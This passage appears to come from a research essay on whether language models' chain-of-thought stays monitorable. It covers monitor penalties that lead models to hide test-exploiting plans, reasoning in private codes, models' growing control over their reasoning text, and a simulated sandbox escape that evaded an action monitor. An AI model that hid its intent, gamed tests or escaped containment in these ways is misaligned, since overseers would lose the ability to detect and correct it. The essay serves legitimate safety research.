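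Viteri and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the text by damaging it, for example by cutting it short or altering its characters. The damage generally hurt the predictions of the model with Markovian training more than those of a comparison model that also had access to the question. We would expect this if the bypass were closed. The masked-image experiment on latent tokens had a similar result, since replacing the latents mattered only after the model lost access to the relevant region of the image.

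However, a trace can be essential to the answer without containing the reasoning. If the first pass can work out in its layers that 7 + 5 is 12, a trace that just reads "12" satisfies the method. It would also pass the perturbation test, because damaging it would ruin the answer. Markovian training ensures that information about the answer passes through the trace, but the calculation appears there only if the first pass can't do it in its layers.

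*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between monitoring what steps a model took and monitoring what influenced its answer, which this kind of test treats as the same. A model recommending a medicine may need to write out a dosage calculation and still leave out that a hint in the prompt decided which medicine it chose. The paper also replaces the usual division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with several levels of necessity.

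### Penalties on what the text contains

A penalty on content usually relies on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning during training. The model loses reward if the monitor detects something objectionable, such as a plan to cheat. Whether this reduces cheating depends on how much the model needs to write the plan down.

Suppose cheating on a coding task earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.7 on average, and the penalty for a visible plan is 0.5. Let c be the reward a cheating model loses by working without a written plan.

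| Behaviour | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes the plan | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing it | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| Works honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Without the penalty, the best policy is to cheat openly. With the penalty, the best policy is honest work if c is above 0.3 and silent cheating if c is below 0.3, and the monitor's record looks equally clean in both cases.

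In a 2025 study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by exploiting flaws in the tests. Limited training against a monitor improved the model's behaviour. With more training, the model still exploited the tests at a substantial rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intent, so the monitor missed most of it. Later work found that such training can change the wording of the reasoning without removing the reasoning itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Skaf and colleagues in which models penalised for certain reasoning kept using it when it helped with the task, in a form the penalty didn't catch.

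How far models can take reasoning in code is less certain. Anwar and colleagues report that in earlier tests, current models could reason in simple codes when instructed to, but did so less well as the text became more complex. A model needs no code to leave something out, so omission is the more immediate risk for most content penalties.

Bakker and Anwar also rewarded informative reasoning in their second degraded model, which had been trained against a monitor. It too became more monitorable, so the loss was at least partly reversible. This fits the idea that the penalty had changed what the model tended to write more than what it could do without writing.

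### Training on the reasoning by accident

Companies have also accidentally applied training pressure to the chain of thought. A reward model or grader is supposed to receive only the final output, but a software error can give it the reasoning as well. Any reasoning that fails the grader's criteria then lowers the reward.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, collects the incidents Anthropic has disclosed. The largest affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, the exposure seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid such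 training.

Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one, though the person inspecting it has to know what to look for. For the smaller error, the chance is below 1%. Redwood suggests a better, automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes.

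OpenAI made a similar mistake. The language models that graded some of its reinforcement learning runs could see the reasoning. The models trained in those runs included GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

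This doesn't conflict with the experiments on deliberate penalties, because a grader that sees the reasoning while judging something else applies much weaker pressure than a monitor used only to penalize certain thoughts. In the example above, the grader's effect would be like a penalty of 0.01 for a visible plan. If c is larger than 0.01, cheating openly remains the best policy and the text stays informative.

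Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the accidents were not the main cause of uninformative reasoning in Anthropic's models. He thinks these models write less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between thinking and output, so habits learned when training rewards polished output carry over to the thinking. If so, keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't fully protect it. A reader commenting on the post quotes a statement that the 8% error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and maths environments, and wonders whether models control their reasoning differently on coding tasks. Comparing coding tasks with the affected ones could isolate some of the error's effect, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

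### What a monitor needs from the text

The failures so far fall on two sides of one equation. Let Y be the thing the monitor wants to predict, such as whether the model cheated, Z the reasoning, and X whatever else the monitor can see. If the monitor gives probabilities m(y|x,z), its average log loss is

H(Y|X,Z) + E[D_KL(p(y|x,z)‖m(y|x,z))]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reader of the text. The second is the extra loss incurred because this particular monitor can't extract all the information in the text. Monitoring works well only if both are small. The distortion of a VAE splits in the same way, into loss due to information missing from the code and loss due to information the decoder fails to use.

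Suppose a model cheats on half of its tasks, so Y has one bit of entropy, and the monitor sees only the reasoning. If the reasoning contains no information about the cheating, the first term is one bit, and no monitor can do better than guess. If the reasoning identifies the cheating exactly, but in a private code, the first term is zero and the second term can still be one bit. The monitor's score is the same in both cases, but a better monitor helps only when the reasoning is in code.

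In practice, monitoring can fail in more places. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions that monitoring depends on, with an indicator that developers could publish for each. Even if the text is informative, the last condition can fail because the monitor is weak or colludes with the model. When several indicators show problems at once, the paper treats the earliest failed condition in the chain as the place where monitoring first failed.

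Mutual information is a poor measure of the second condition because it can be the same for a plain text and its encrypted version. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which depends on who is reading. For a class of readers V, it is the improvement in the best score any of them can reach when they get the text:

usable information = best score with X and Z − best score with X alone

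The score can be accuracy, or any other measure that suits the task. They then compare two readers. The receiver knows any code the text may contain. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is

Δ = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel

Suppose both readers solve 50% of a set of problems without the reasoning. With the reasoning, the receiver solves 90% and the sentinel 60%. The usable information is 40 points for the receiver and 10 for the sentinel, a gap of 30 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's 40 points gives 0.75, so three-quarters of the useful content is inaccessible to the sentinel. A stronger sentinel that solves 80% with the same reasoning would reduce this to 0.25.

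This approach avoids a problem with older tests for hidden messages, which compare a suspicious text with a sample known to contain none. Nobody has such a sample of a model's reasoning. Odd wording is also an unreliable sign, since it can be a harmless by-product of training, and a hidden message can look completely normal. In controlled experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap changed systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. An earlier method by Roger keeps the reader fixed and paraphrases the text, but its result depends on whether the paraphrase preserves the ordinary meaning.

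The comparison depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. If the sentinel is worse at maths, it will get less from plain reasoning, and the gap will wrongly suggest that the reasoning is encoded. The measure also can't detect when a model bypasses its written reasoning, because neither reader then gains anything from the text and the gap is zero. A low gap is reassuring only alongside evidence that the receiver needs the text, such as the perturbation tests used for Markovian training.

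### How well models control their reasoning text

A model with an incentive to mislead a monitor would also need enough control over its reasoning to do so. In March 2026 this looked like a substantial obstacle. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks that paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted the failure in their reasoning but did not correct it.

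Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, while longer reasoning reduced it. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on maths. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

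METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, easily trained away some of the weakness by fine-tuning models to follow instructions about their reasoning. Compliance on OpenAI's test rose by an average of 5.9%. The training instructions overlapped with those in the test, but the rise was still 5.0% after METR removed the most similar one.

The larger change came with GPT-6 Astra in September. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controllability, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. According to a system card passage that Gizmodo quotes, just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately in one evaluation.

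A modest gain in reliability can produce a large jump in this score. Suppose a model has 100 independent chances to break an instruction in each trace. It would score 16.1% if it slipped on 1.8% of them, and 60.9% if it slipped on 0.5%. At the higher slip rate, halving the trace to 50 chances would raise the score from 16% to 40%, even though the model was no more reliable. Real slips are not independent, but the calculation suggests why long reasoning was so hard to control, and why a length penalty could make control easier even if nobody penalised the content.

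Controllability is only an indirect measure of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the monitoring test. A model might write in lower case on request and still reveal everything of interest. The evidence about Astra is stronger because its results on direct tests of monitorability also got worse.

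Pachocki and colleagues found in November that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. This seems to contradict the March result for OLMo-3-7B. That model trained only on maths, without an instruction-following stage first, so its tenfold drop may not generalise to commercial models, which train on a mixture of tasks. Pachocki and colleagues treat control and the ability to reason without text as imperfect proxies, but conclude from the two together that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

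The UK AI Security Institute found similar results in tests it summarises in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but keeping this up over tens of thousands of words was still difficult. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave such content out unprompted.

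If written reasoning becomes uninformative, the obvious fallback is to monitor actions. The institute also tested a monitor that saw only models' actions as they tried to escape a simulated sandbox. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

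### Telling a penalty from greater capability

Monitorability can drop because a penalty changes what a model writes, or because a gain in ability changes what it needs to write. Comparing successive commercial models can't separate these causes, because the training data, architecture and rewards change together. Experiments that alter the training of one model are more informative.

| Case | Pressure on the text | Result | Likely explanation |
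|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and Anwar's compressed model | Compression | Less monitorable, then improved by further training | Mostly a change in what the model writes |
| Baker and colleagues' coding model | Strong penalty from a monitor | Cheating continued, with less sign of it in the text | The penalty |
| OpenAI's accidental grading | Weak and indirect | No clear reduction | Pressure too weak, or effect too subtle to measure |
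| GPT-6 Astra | None intended | Less monitorable, with better control and better silent reasoning | Mostly capability, possibly architecture |

The last row is the best evidence that monitorability can decline without a deliberate penalty. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. Habits rewarded in the final answer may still carry over to the reasoning, as Greenblatt suspects they do in Claude, but that wouldn't readily explain why Astra can solve much harder maths problems with no written working. The link that Pachocki and colleagues found between better text prediction and silent reasoning explains this more directly.

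Reinforcement learning partly fits both explanations. It can teach a general skill, such as following instructions precisely, that also gives a model more control over its reasoning. This happens without any penalty on the reasoning, but it still depends on which rewards the developer chose. Calling the whole decline a by-product of intelligence would therefore make it sound more inevitable than the evidence warrants.

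The two causes also reinforce each other, because a stronger model loses less by keeping its plan out of the text. In the coding example, suppose a stronger model can cheat without a written plan at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.4. The penalty of 0.5 made honest work the best policy for the weaker model, but under the same penalty the stronger model does best by cheating without writing down its plan.
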